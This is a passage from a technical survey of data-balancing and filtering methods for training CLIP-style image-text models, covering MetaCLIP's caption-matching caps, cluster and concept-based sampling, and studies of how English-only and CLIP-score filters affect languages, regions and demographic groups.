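OpenAI took up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each of its 500,000 search queries. According to Radford and colleagues, the query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. OpenAI added two-word phrases, the titles of frequently searched Wikipedia articles, and any WordNet entries not already on the list.

Xu and colleagues rebuilt this list for MetaCLIP:

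| Part of the list | Entries | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Words in English Wikipedia | 251,465 | At least 100 occurrences |
| Two-word phrases in Wikipedia | 100,646 | The words occur together far more often than chance predicts |
| WordNet entries | 86,654 | None |
| Wikipedia article titles | 61,235 | Enough page views |

They had to guess the cut-offs for phrases and titles. They set the phrase cut-off so that about 100,000 phrases qualified, then filled the remaining places with the most viewed titles. They also tried a simpler list of the 500,000 most frequent terms in the captions, but it worked less well because many of its rarer terms were misspelled or badly written.

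The next step is to search every caption for every entry. About half of the English pairs contain no entry, and discarding them removes many file names and product codes without a special rule. The remaining 1.6 billion pairs contain 5.6 billion matches, an average of 3.5 per caption, and 120 million of those matches are for the word "of".

These matches are spread extremely unevenly across the list. Of its entries, 114,000 appear in no caption, while 16,000 (3.2% of the list) have more than 20,000 matches each and account for 94.5% of all matches. The other 370,000 entries average fewer than 1,000 matches each.

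### Sampling under a cap

If entry $e$ has $n_e$ matches and the cap is $t$, the MetaCLIP algorithm gives the entry a sampling probability of

$$p_e = \min\left(1, \frac{t}{n_e}\right)$$

It then makes a separate random draw for each entry in a caption and keeps the pair if any draw succeeds. For a caption that matches the set of entries $M$, the probability of staying in the dataset is therefore

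$$P(\text{keep}) = 1 - \prod_{e \in M} (1 - p_e)$$

Like OpenAI, Xu and colleagues set $t$ to 20,000. A caption that matches only "photo" (54 million matches), "of" (120 million) and "the" (87 million) has almost no chance, but one more word can change that:

| Entries in the caption | Matches of the rarest entry | Probability of keeping the pair |
|---|---|---|
| "photo", "of", "the" | 54 million | 0.0008 |
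| The same and "Tokyo" | 713,000 | 0.03 |
| The same and "Spokane" | 53,000 | 0.38 |
| The same and "bandages" | 12,000 | 1 |

Whether a caption is kept depends largely on its rarest entry, and any caption with a tail entry stays. Long captions are more likely to be kept because they have more chances to contain a tail entry. Generic words do little harm, since each adds so little to the probability of keeping a caption. When Xu and colleagues removed words such as "photo" and "image" from the list of entries, the results hardly changed.

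For "photo", the cap limits only the pairs that enter through the draws made for that word, about 20,000 on average. A caption that also contains "bandages" enters even if those draws miss it. Xu and colleagues write that only 20,000 captions containing "photo" remain among the 400 million selected, but their algorithm doesn't enforce that limit. It keeps a quarter of the matched pairs overall, and if captions with "photo" survived at that rate, 13.5 million of them would remain.

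The same goes for real subjects. A cap of 20,000 on "dog" leaves many more than 20,000 images of dogs, because many of their captions also name a breed, a town or a brand. Common subjects therefore still outnumber rare ones in the balanced data, though by a smaller margin.

### What balancing adds to accuracy

To measure the effect of each step, Xu and colleagues trained the same small encoder (ViT-B/32) on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, from different sets:

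| Training data | Pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web pairs, all languages | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| Raw English pairs | 400 million | 57.4% |
| Pairs that match the word list | 400 million | 60.8% |
| All pairs that match the word list | 1.6 billion | 61.9% |
| Matched and balanced pairs | 400 million | 65.5% |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | 63.4% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 60.0% |

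Matching added 3.4 percentage points and balancing another 4.7, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.1 points. The figure for LAION-400M is less certain, because the same paper reports 62.9% for a released model of this size trained on that dataset. The balanced set did better than LAION-400M on either figure, and it was built without using a trained model to score its pairs.

Balancing adds no new pairs for rare concepts, so its benefit must come from showing the model the existing ones more often. An unbalanced sample of 400 million pairs contains only about a quarter of the pairs that match rare concepts, while a balanced set of the same size contains all of them. The full matched pool also contains them all, but in 12.8 billion training examples the model sees each pair in the pool only 8 times, compared with 32 times for the balanced set. Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm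 of frequency, so extra exposure should help most where examples are scarce.

Results on individual tests fit this explanation. Training on the balanced set instead of all 1.6 billion matched pairs raised accuracy on 200 bird species from 50.8% to 63.4% and on aircraft models from 19.9% to 26.8%. Accuracy fell on car models from 77.0% to 70.7% and on handwritten digits from 58.2% to 41.5%. Cars are common in web advertising, and "1", "2" and "3" are among the 20 most frequent entries, so the cap probably removed many pairs useful for these tests.

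Part of the improvement may come from cleaner captions rather than more even proportions. Xu and colleagues asked people to rate how well the text described the image in 100 random pairs from the balanced data and 100 from the unbalanced data. The average rating was 4.41 out of 5 for balanced pairs and 3.72 for unbalanced ones. A cap removes much of the boilerplate that shops and photo sites repeat, without needing a specific rule to filter it out.

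At this scale, changing the cap from 20,000 instances to 15,000 or 35,000 moved ImageNet accuracy by no more than 0.1 points. For a larger pool of 10.7 billion matched pairs, the researchers compared a cap of 20,000, which left 1 billion pairs, with one of 170,000, which left 2.5 billion. They trained a large encoder (ViT-L/14) for the same number of steps on each set, and it scored 79.0% on ImageNet with the stricter cap and 79.2% with the looser one. The stricter cap gave better results for birds (83.1% against 80.1%) and aircraft (48.9% against 44.6%), while the looser one was better for cars (88.7% against 86.5%).

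### What the captions leave out

MetaCLIP selects image-caption pairs using only their captions, so a developer can drop about 90% of the English pairs before downloading any images. However, the method can balance only the concepts that the captions mention.

Captions usually leave out most of what an image shows. Ghosh and colleagues tagged the objects in 128 million web images and then searched the alt-text of a million of them for the tags. The exact word for a tagged concept appeared 3.9% of the time. Accepting synonyms and similar spellings raised this to between 10% and 33%, depending on how strict the matching was. Some of these omissions are harmless, since few people would mention a wall behind a sofa. But if the captions on sofa pictures give only prices, counting words can't show whether the pool contains ten thousand of those pictures or ten million.

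Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024) argue in *DINOv2 Meets Text* that balancing the captions would also balance the images if the two matched perfectly, but on the web they often don't. They give examples such as "click to enlarge" and "Certified pre-owned 2018". The second caption could describe a car of any make.

A related problem is that the cap applies to all meanings of an ambiguous word together. If 95% of the captions with "crane" are about construction machines and 5% are about birds, about 95% of the captions sampled for that entry will still be about machines.

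The word list also has gaps. It matches 703 of ImageNet's 998 distinct class names, but only one of the 200 bird names in the test above. Accuracy on those birds still rose by more than 12 points, so balancing must have worked through other words, perhaps including parts of the names, such as "albatross". The original list covers only English, though a later version, MetaCLIP 2, extends it to other languages.

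### Balancing by image clusters

An alternative is to group the images themselves by running a clustering algorithm, usually k-means, on their embeddings. This requires no handwritten list of concepts, and a photo of a sofa is still grouped with similar photos even if its caption is useless. Most of these projects use embeddings from a version of DINO, an encoder that learns from images without any text.

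Jose and colleagues used both image clusters and captions to choose data for training a text encoder to match a frozen DINOv2 image encoder. They balanced the pool once with MetaCLIP's method and once by sampling less from large image clusters, then kept only the pairs selected both times. This requires a large pool, because if each procedure keeps a quarter of the pairs and the choices are independent, only a sixteenth will remain.

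Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters*, set each cluster's share by how varied it is, not by how large it is. They first removed near-duplicates, which otherwise dominate many clusters, and pairs with low CLIP scores. For each cluster $j$ they then measured the average distance from its members to its centre, $d_{\text{intra}}$, and from its centre to the centres of the 20 nearest clusters, $d_{\text{inter}}$. The cluster's target share of the dataset is

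$$P_j = \frac{e^{C_j/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{C_i/\tau}}, \qquad C_j = d_{\text{inter},j} \cdot d_{\text{intra},j}$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. Suppose a cluster of phone cases has a value of 0.2 for both distances, while a cluster of street scenes has 0.5 and 0.6. Their products are 0.04 and 0.30, so the street scenes get about 13 times as many places, even if the phone cases are more numerous. Within each cluster, the method keeps the pictures furthest from the centre, on the assumption that typical ones teach the model less.

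A small model trained on 112 million pairs chosen in this way beat a public model trained on LAION-400M by 1.1 points on ImageNet, using 27.7% of the training compute. But the method spreads data evenly over the space of images, which does not necessarily help rare concepts. Abbas and colleagues divided 277 million images into 500 clusters, so the average cluster held over half a million images, and a single snake species would have been a tiny part of one. Liang and colleagues also note that small clusters can lose a larger proportion of their images than big ones.

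Their own method, DynamiCS, repeats pictures from small clusters. If cluster $i$ has $c_i$ pictures and one pass of training uses $T$ examples in total, the cluster supplies

$$S_i = \frac{c_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_j c_j^{\alpha}} \cdot T$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary random sampling, and with $\alpha = 0$ every cluster supplies the same number of examples. Liang and colleagues chose 0.2, so a cluster of a million pictures supplies only about four times as many examples as a cluster of a thousand, because $1{,}000^{0.2} \approx 4$.

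They compared several values of $\alpha$ in short training runs on a DataComp pool that a data filtering network had already cleaned:

| $\alpha$ | ImageNet | Let It Wag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal shares) | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.2 | 39.2% | 20.2% |
| 0.4 | 38.2% | 19.6% |
| 0.6 | 36.9% | 17.5% |
| 0.8 | 36.4% | 15.6% |
| 1 (random sampling) | 33.8% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 5.1% |

Balancing concepts more evenly than the web does improved results on both tests, with a larger gain on the rare concepts in Let It Wag. Setting $\alpha$ to 2, which exaggerates the web's imbalance, cut accuracy on rare concepts by more than half.

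DynamiCS also draws a new selection for each pass through the data, so pictures from a large cluster that are left out of one pass can appear in the next. In a longer run, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 68.0% with a fixed selection to 69.2%. Xu and colleagues had seen a smaller gain, from 65.5% to 66.1%, when they sampled during training instead of fixing the dataset in advance.

A DynamiCS model trained on LAION-400M, of which 298 million images were still online, reached 67.5% on ImageNet and 45.5% on Let It Wag after 299 GPU-hours. A model trained in the usual way on the full dataset took over 10,000 GPU-hours to reach 67.1% and 39.1%. Much of the reduction in GPU-hours comes from training mostly on small images and on far fewer examples, not from balancing alone.

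### Balanced batches from tagged images

Clusters have no names, so a developer can't easily request more pictures of a particular object, such as a gate valve. Ghosh and colleagues instead labelled every picture. Their dataset, DataConcept, contains 128 million pairs from DataComp's largest pool. They merged several lists of object names into 19,261 concepts, had the tagging model RAM++ suggest concepts for each picture, and kept those that an object detector could locate. The detector found 12,253 of the concepts at least once. It detected "man" 21 million times, while the median concept had 489 detections. The team also used a captioning model to write a new caption for every picture, based on its alt-text and tags.

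Their sampling method, concept-aware batch sampling, uses the tags to build each training batch from a larger random draw. It adds one picture at a time, and at each step it chooses the picture $i$ with the highest score:

$$h(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}_i|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} \begin{cases} \dfrac{t_c - n_c}{t_c} + \dfrac{1}{F_c} & \text{if } n_c < t_c \\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

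Here $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of concepts in the picture, $n_c$ is how often concept $c$ is already in the batch, $t_c$ is its target, and $F_c$ is how often it occurs in the random draw. Suppose each concept's target is 40. A picture tagged only "gate valve" scores $1 + 1 = 2$ if it is the only one in the draw. A picture tagged only "dog" scores about 0.26 if the batch already has 30 dogs and the draw has 200, so the method adds the gate valve first. Once a concept exceeds its target, the method excludes all remaining pictures that contain it.

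In runs of 128 million examples with ordinary alt-text, this raised a small CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 17.3% to 21.9%. The researchers also tested a fixed MetaCLIP-style cap on their image tags. A cap of 20,000 per concept left only 14 million pairs, and accuracy fell to 15.1%, below random sampling. A cap of 70,000 left 25.6 million pairs and gave 18.2% accuracy. A sensible cap therefore depends on the size of the pool and the number of concepts on the list.

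This comparison mainly shows the advantage of building balanced batches during training over selecting a fixed subset. It does not test images against captions, since both methods used the same tags. The model trained on the fixed subset for five passes, while batch sampling could draw on the whole pool. Batch sampling also helped after filtering. When training used only the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 27.3% to 30.1%.

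In a run ten times as long, training on random batches at first took 3.2 times as many steps as the method to reach the same ImageNet accuracy. The advantage narrowed later, by which point the method may have repeated some pictures up to 50 times. Ghosh and colleagues have not tested the method at the scale of current commercial models.

### Selection by sparse concepts

A tagger can assign only the names on its list, and most of those are names of objects. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) counts visual patterns without needing to name them. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list tends to respond to one recurring pattern, such as a beak, a texture or a hand. The list has 16,384 positions, and the autoencoder runs on DINOv3 embeddings of small patches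 of each image.

If $x_i[c]$ is the strength of pattern $c$ in image $i$, the method looks for a subset $S$ of a given size with a high value of

$$F(S) = \sum_{c} \log\left(1 + \sum_{i \in S} x_i[c]\right)$$

Because of the logarithm, each further example of a pattern adds less to the total. An image that contains a new pattern at strength 1 adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the subset already has a thousand such images, another one adds only 0.001.

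This rule would also reward odd pictures that resemble nothing else. To limit that, Zhang and colleagues replace $x_i[c]$ with

$$\tilde{x}_i[c] = x_i[c] + \beta \sum_{t:\, i \in \mathcal{N}(t)} a_{ti}\, x_t[c]$$

where $\mathcal{N}(t)$ contains the three nearest neighbours of image $t$, $a_{ti}$ measures how similar the two images are, and $\beta$ is a weight. An image thus gets credit for patterns in other images that have it as a close neighbour, and an isolated image gets none.

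One test of the correction trained an ordinary classifier on 10% of a collection of bird photographs. Choosing the photographs with the full method gave 42.9% accuracy, and leaving out the neighbour term lowered this to 37.9%. Choosing the images with the rarest patterns gave 33.1%, below the 35.6% from random selection. Images with rare patterns are useful only if they also represent something that will appear again in the model's inputs.

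Some of the rare patterns that helped were not parts of birds, such as hands, which appear in only 160 of the 23,929 training photographs. A random tenth of the data included 20 photographs with hands, while the selected tenth included 60, spread over 50 kinds of bird. The classifier's accuracy on test photographs with hands nearly doubled, so it had evidently learned to cope with them.

When the researchers trained CLIP on 30% of the pairs in CC12M, their selection method reached 16.6% on ImageNet, compared with 15.4% for the best competing methods and 12.9% for random selection. Training for the same number of steps on all of CC12M gave 32.4%. CC12M is already clean, and it is so small that training on 30% of it repeats each selected pair about 45 times. The result supports using the method to choose a small subset, but gives no reason to discard data from a pool of this size.

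### Flat proportions, the original order or a particular task

These methods differ in what they count, how much work they add and how the researchers tested them on uncommon things:

| Method | What it balances | Added work | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP | Words in captions | Text matching, before any download | 200 bird species | 50.8% | 63.4% |
| Concept-aware batch sampling | Tagged objects | Tagging and detection for every image; five pairs drawn for each one used | Let It Wag | 5.1% | 7.5% |
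| DynamiCS | Image clusters | About 24 GPU-hours, once, for 130 million images | Let It Wag | 36.2% | 46.5% |
| Sparse-concept selection | Visual patterns | 1.3 hours on one CPU server for 12 million images, plus computing the patterns | Birds with a hand in the picture | 28.6% | 51.4% |

The gains can't be compared across rows because the models, datasets and training lengths differ. The last row is for a bird classifier, not a CLIP model. DynamiCS has the clearest evidence of gains on rare concepts in contrastive training, because both of its figures come from models that saw the same number of examples, drawn afresh from the same pool in each pass.

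Liang and colleagues describe MetaCLIP as aiming for an even distribution, unlike their own method, which aims to keep the clusters in their original order of size. The contrast is weaker in practice because MetaCLIP reduces only the entries with the most matches. An entry with 20 matches and one with 20,000 both keep all their matches, so the distribution stays uneven. In the tests of $\alpha$, complete flattening scored 0.7 points below the best setting on both ImageNet and Let It Wag, a small difference for single short runs.

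How the images were clustered mattered much more. K-means had split common subjects into many similar clusters, and each received nearly the same share of the data as a cluster for a rare subject. When Liang and colleagues merged clusters with similar centres, reducing the number from 50,000 to about 10,800, ImageNet accuracy rose from 34.9% to 39.2%. Giving clusters nearly equal shares can therefore still leave subjects very unevenly represented.

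Even with well-chosen concepts, the best proportions depend on what the model is for. Compared with training on a fixed random half of the data, the longer DynamiCS runs raised accuracy on bird species from 50.7% to 65.2% but lowered accuracy on car models from 83.7% to 74.7%. MetaCLIP's cap involved the same trade-off. A developer who needs to recognise cars would want a higher $\alpha$, a looser cap or a separate allowance for cars. Zhang and colleagues also adjusted their method to the task, using a neighbour weight of 0.05 for bird species and car models and 2 for general image collections.

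Ghosh and colleagues made this choice explicit by offering two scoring rules. ImageNet photographs mostly show one object, while the retrieval tests use busy scenes, so their rule for retrieval ignores balance and picks the pictures with the most tagged objects. This rule raised a small CLIP model's score on the Flickr30k retrieval test from 16.2% to 21.9%. The fixed subset capped at 70,000 per concept, which had slightly improved ImageNet accuracy, lowered the Flickr30k score to 11.6%. A developer could write a similar rule for any attribute a tagger can label, including the gender of the people shown.

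## Languages, regions and groups of people that filters remove

Balancing can only use the pairs that earlier filters kept, and those filters remove more data from some parts of the world than from others. Many developers keep only pairs with English captions, which discards more than half of the web's image-caption pairs. Captions in other languages also tend to get low CLIP scores because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so a CLIP-score filter tends to remove them even without an explicit language rule. Either filter can raise accuracy on standard tests while removing much of the pool's data about some countries or groups of people.

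### What a CLIP-score filter keeps

Rachel Hong and colleagues audited the CLIP-score filter in *Who's in and who's out?* They took the smallest version of CommonPool, with 12.8 million pairs, and kept the 30% with the highest scores from OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model. They then compared pass rates, meaning the share of a group's pairs that the filter kept. CommonPool has no record of who appears in a picture, so they inferred it:

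| Attribute | How the researchers inferred it | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Identity terms | Searching captions for words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "woman" | Captions in the pool |
| Gender and age | Rekognition, Amazon's face-analysis service | 11,000 images with one face |
| Gender and race | Similarity to photographs of 597 people who had stated their own gender and race | The same images |
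| Language | A language detector | 100,000 captions |
| Country | The ending of the web address | 12.8 million pairs |
| Country | The location of the server | 770,000 pairs |

These labels are rough because Rekognition assigns only two genders and a website's server may be in another country. The researchers also set aside their results for "white" and "black" because captions with these words mostly described clothes.

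Captions that contained "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed the CLIP filter much less often than captions with other identity terms. Earlier research had found the same pattern in a text dataset filtered with a list of banned words. CLIP has no such list, and nobody trained it to detect offensive text. One possible reason is that a photograph rarely shows a person's sexual orientation, so even an accurate caption may match the image poorly. Whatever the reason, a model trained on the filtered data gets fewer examples with these words.

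Language made a large difference. English captions made up 35.5% of the sample and had a pass rate of 48%. Because the filter keeps 30% of all pairs, the pass rate for the other languages combined must have been about

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.355 \times 0.48}{0.645} \approx 0.20$$

Filtering raised the English share of the data from 36% to about 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates. Languages that were rarer in the pool tended to have lower pass rates. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes the largest share from groups that already had the least data.

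Image-caption pairs from non-Western websites also passed filtering less often, whether the researchers identified a site's region by its web address or by its server's location. Among English captions alone, the gap narrowed, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Language therefore explains only part of the regional gap.

Among images with a single face, Rekognition labelled 42.1% more faces male than female before filtering and 63.9% more after. These figures imply pass rates of about 29% for male faces and 25% for female ones. Among the young, female faces were more common than male ones and had higher pass rates, but above the age of 20 the reverse was true.

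The results for race do not fit exclusion amplification. Two thirds of the faces were matched to White people using CLIP's embeddings, yet these images had a lower pass rate than those matched to Latino or Black people. Only images matched to Asian people had a lower pass rate. The race labels are also the least reliable. When the researchers tested the labeling method on people whose race they knew, it was right for 91% of them overall but for only 65% of Latina women.

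Unequal pass rates do not prove that CLIP would score two otherwise identical pairs differently because of who is in the picture, since some groups may appear more often on websites with careful captions. Stock-photo sites, where buyers find pictures by searching for words, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website. This kind of audit also can't show how much the missing pairs matter to a trained model.

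### Training with and without an English-only rule

*No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) measured how filtering affects models by training the same SigLIP model on three versions of WebLI, Google's private web collection. The first version had only pairs with English captions, and the second had pairs in all languages, with minimal filtering. The third had the same images as the second, but with every non-English caption machine-translated into English, which helps separate the effect of the images from the effect of the language. The researchers trained three models on each version, using 10 billion examples per model.

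They used four tests with pictures from many parts of the world, along with the usual ImageNet and COCO:

| Test | What the pictures show | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | Household items in 63 countries, with the family's income | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| GeoDE | 40 kinds of object in six world regions | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| GLDv2 | 884 landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
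| MaRVL | Concepts chosen by speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | Objects and animals, mostly from Western countries | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption | Everyday scenes, mostly from Western countries | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |
| COCO, finding the image | The same | 42.9% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

The English-only model was better on ImageNet and COCO, and the translated global model was better on the four diverse tests. All these differences were statistically significant, but among the diverse tests, only the landmark test had a difference of two points or more. The English-only model labeled the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada, and São Paulo's cathedral as the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal. More than half of the gain on landmarks came from translating the captions, probably because the test prompts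 were also in English.

Accuracy on Dollar Street also varies with household income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of items in homes with a monthly income of up to $200, and 62.4% in homes with more than about $2,000. Training on translated global data narrowed the gap from 32.5 points to 27.4. The English-only rule therefore accounts for about a sixth of the gap. Much of the rest may exist because few web pages in any language show the belongings of very poor families.

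Pouget and colleagues also tested the image encoders without the text encoders. They trained a small linear classifier to identify a picture's country from its embedding. With up to 25 training pictures per country from GeoDE, the classifier was right for 23.2% of pictures with the English-only encoder and 37.1% with the global one. The English-only encoder had evidently learned less about how places differ. A classifier can identify a country from vegetation or the writing on signs, so this test doesn't measure how well an encoder recognises the things in a picture.

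A test in many languages does not necessarily cover many cultures. Crossmodal-3600 has 3,600 photographs with captions by native speakers of 36 languages. The three kinds of model did not differ significantly when the researchers used its English captions or English translations of the other captions. After looking at the photographs, they concluded that tourists had probably taken most of those from non-Western countries. Of the 100 photographs for Arabic, 12 showed cars.

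### Combining English and global data

A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by using both kinds of data. Pouget and colleagues kept the total length of training the same and changed the order or the proportions. In this table, "global" means global data with translated captions:

| Training data | ImageNet | GLDv2 |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 70.4% | 43.8% |
| English, then global for the last sixth | 68.5% | 46.2% |
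| Global, then English for the last sixth | 70.3% | 45.9% |
| Both throughout, in equal parts | 69.7% | 48.3% |
| Global only | 68.2% | 49.5% |

The model that finished with English data matched the English-only model on ImageNet and scored two points higher on landmarks. The model trained on the equal mixture scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet and 4.5 points higher on landmarks. Finishing with global data was worse, because that model lost almost as much on ImageNet as the global-only model but gained much less on landmarks.

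Global data kept most of its advantage on diverse tests after quality filtering. Pouget and colleagues dropped about 60% of the pairs with a filter they had trained on global data, then compared English-only and translated global data again in shorter runs. The model trained on global data scored 2.2 points higher on Dollar Street and 2.5 points higher on landmarks, with no real difference on GeoDE. It scored only 0.6 points lower on ImageNet.

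Translating captions before filtering lets an English-trained filter score pairs it would otherwise reject because of their language. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Thao Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used this method and found that the additional foreign pairs improved accuracy even on ImageNet. Pouget and colleagues had found that foreign data lowered ImageNet accuracy, but the loss shrank once they filtered the data. Foreign pages may therefore improve results on English tests if filtering removes their bad captions.

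### One hundred billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data alone would help. They built WebLI-100B, a set of 100 billion image-text pairs, removing only harmful images and personal information, and drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from it. Each model was trained on up to 100 billion examples, which meant 100 passes over the smallest set, 10 over the middle one or one over the largest.

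These are the results for their largest encoder, ViT-H/14:

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 51.4% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Dollar Street | 50.0% | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| GLDv2 | 51.9% | 59.9% | 61.2% |
| Naming the country, Dollar Street | 35.4% | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| Naming the country, GeoDE | 43.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
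| Retrieval, high-resource languages | 46.6% | 56.9% | 58.2% |
| Retrieval, low-resource languages | 13.4% | 26.3% | 29.1% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on the Western tests as a group, but it significantly improved results on the tests of cultural diversity. Most of that gain came from naming the country. Recognition of household items and landmarks improved by just over one point, compared with 0.7 points on ImageNet. With the next smaller encoder, accuracy on Dollar Street fell slightly, from 51.9% to 51.0%. The evidence that cultural diversity keeps improving with scale is therefore good for regional detail in the embeddings but weak for object recognition.

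More training data did little to narrow the income gap, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it reduces disparities. On Dollar Street, the gap between the poorest and richest households shrank from 29.9 to 29.0 points for the smallest model and from 33.0 to 32.1 for the largest, but grew from 29.8 to 30.4 for the middle one. The gap between world regions on GeoDE did shrink for all three model sizes. The training data had no quality or language filter, so filtering cannot be the main cause of the income gap.

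Low-resource languages gained about twice as much from the extra data as other languages did. In Telugu, which makes up 0.036% of the data, the largest model's accuracy at finding the right image for a caption rose from 15.6% to 20.4%. But accuracy stayed below 1% in Maori, which makes up only 0.001% of the data, or about a million of the 100 billion pairs.

Balancing the languages was much more effective than adding data. Wang and colleagues raised each of seven low-resource languages to 1% of the training data and retrained the mid-sized encoder (ViT-L/16). With 10 billion pairs, its accuracy at finding the right Swahili caption rose from 18.7% to 32.4%. Using 100 billion pairs without balancing had raised it only to 20.5%. Balancing lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points with 10 billion pairs and by 0.3 points with 100 billion.

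### What quality filters remove from English data

An English-only rule and a quality filter often come together, which makes it hard to tell which of them does the damage. Wang and colleagues separated the two by comparing 5 billion English pairs drawn at random with 5 billion English pairs selected by CLIP score. They also tested a set of the same size that they had selected with a classifier, trained on multilingual web data to recognise matching pairs. After 30 billion examples, the mid-sized encoder had these results:

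| Test | Random | CLIP score | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.7% | 76.1% | 73.6% |
| COCO, finding the caption | 63.0% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Dollar Street | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |
| GeoDE | 93.8% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| GLDv2 | 55.8% | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| Naming the country, Dollar Street | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Naming the country, GeoDE | 31.2% | 21.8% | 13.2% |

Filtering by CLIP score improved results on ImageNet and COCO but lowered accuracy at naming the country by about ten points. The classifier lowered it even more and almost halved accuracy on landmarks. The random set and the CLIP-score set were both in English and the same size, so the CLIP-score filter must have removed regional information that the English pairs contained.

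The effect on recognising things is less consistent. The pairs selected by the classifier gave the best results on Dollar Street. On landmarks, the pairs selected by CLIP score beat the random pairs at all four earlier checkpoints, with a lead of two points after 20 billion examples, and fell behind only at the end of training. Wang and colleagues write that all the filtered sets did worse on tasks other than the Western ones, which is true of the averages but not of every test.

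### A word list for every language

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li et al., 2025) extends MetaCLIP, which needs no filtering model, from English to the rest of the web. It builds a separate list of words and phrases for each language, using Wikipedia text in 329 languages, WordNet entries in 31 languages and the most visited Wikipedia titles. Separate lists matter because the same spelling can have different meanings in different languages. "Mit", for example, means "with" in German but is the name of a university in English. A program detects each caption's language and matches the caption only against that language's list.

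The cap on matches also has to differ between languages. MetaCLIP's cap of 170,000 suits a pool with billions of English pairs, but in a small language hardly any word has that many matches, so the cap would remove almost nothing. Chuang and colleagues therefore hold constant the share of matches that belong to tail entries, meaning those below the cap. If entry $e$ has $n_e$ matches and the cap is $t$, this share is

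$$p = \frac{\sum_{e:\, n_e < t} n_e}{\sum_{e} n_e}$$

In English, entries at or below the cap account for about 6% of all matches. For every other language, the algorithm chooses the cap that gives the same share. Suppose a language has 10 million matches. The algorithm sorts the entries from rarest to most common and adds up their matches until it reaches 600,000. If it gets there at an entry with 900 matches, the cap is 900. An entry with 90,000 matches then has a sampling probability of 0.01, whereas the English cap would have kept every pair that matches it.

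Chuang and colleagues tested each change on a small encoder (ViT-B/32), with the same number of training examples each time. Babel-ImageNet is ImageNet with the class names translated into 280 languages:

| Captions and word lists | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English captions, English list | 67.5% | not tested |
| All captions, English list | 66.9% | not tested |
| All captions, one merged list | 62.1% | 31.2% |
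| Separate lists, English cap for all | 61.1% | 31.5% |
| Separate lists, a cap for each language | 64.7% | 31.5% |

The separate caps raised ImageNet accuracy by 3.6 points and made no difference on Babel-ImageNet. A likely reason is that the English cap had let in huge numbers of pairs with common foreign words, which left less room for English pairs in a training run of fixed length. Even with separate caps, the small model scored 2.8 points lower on ImageNet than the English-only one.

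### Why English accuracy fell in smaller models

Researchers call this loss the curse of multilinguality. One cause is simple arithmetic. English captions make up 44% of the MetaCLIP 2 data, so a model that trains on 13 billion worldwide examples sees fewer than half as many English pairs as an English-only model. Chuang and colleagues made up for this by training on 2.3 times as many examples, using larger batches:

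| Encoder | Training data | Examples | ImageNet | Babel-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | English | 13 billion | 79.5% | not tested |
| ViT-L/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 78.8% | 44.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | English | 13 billion | 80.4% | not tested |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5% | 47.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3% | 50.2% |

The ViT-L/14 model still scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet than its English-only counterpart, although it had seen as many English pairs. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to its limited capacity, since it also had to learn far more words and things. The larger ViT-H/14 gained 0.9 points, but only when it was trained for longer.

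This experiment shows that worldwide data can be added without lowering English accuracy. It does not show that non-English pairs improve English test results more than further training on English pairs would, because there was no English-only run of 29 billion examples. The longer run also used larger batches, which alone could have helped.

Worldwide data helps much more clearly on landmarks. With 13 billion examples in both cases, the ViT-H/14 model's accuracy on GLDv2 rose from 52.8% with English data to 65.8% with worldwide data, while its accuracy on Dollar Street was 37.2% with either. A landmark has a name and usually appears on local web pages, so adding the local language adds many pairs that show it. The same is not true of a poor family's toothbrush or stove, which has no name of its own and does not usually appear on those pages.

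Chuang and colleagues' method still excludes captions that match no entry in its word lists, although they describe it as removing the last filter from the pipeline. A language with a small Wikipedia will have a short list, so more of its captions may fail to match.

### Average accuracy and its hidden costs

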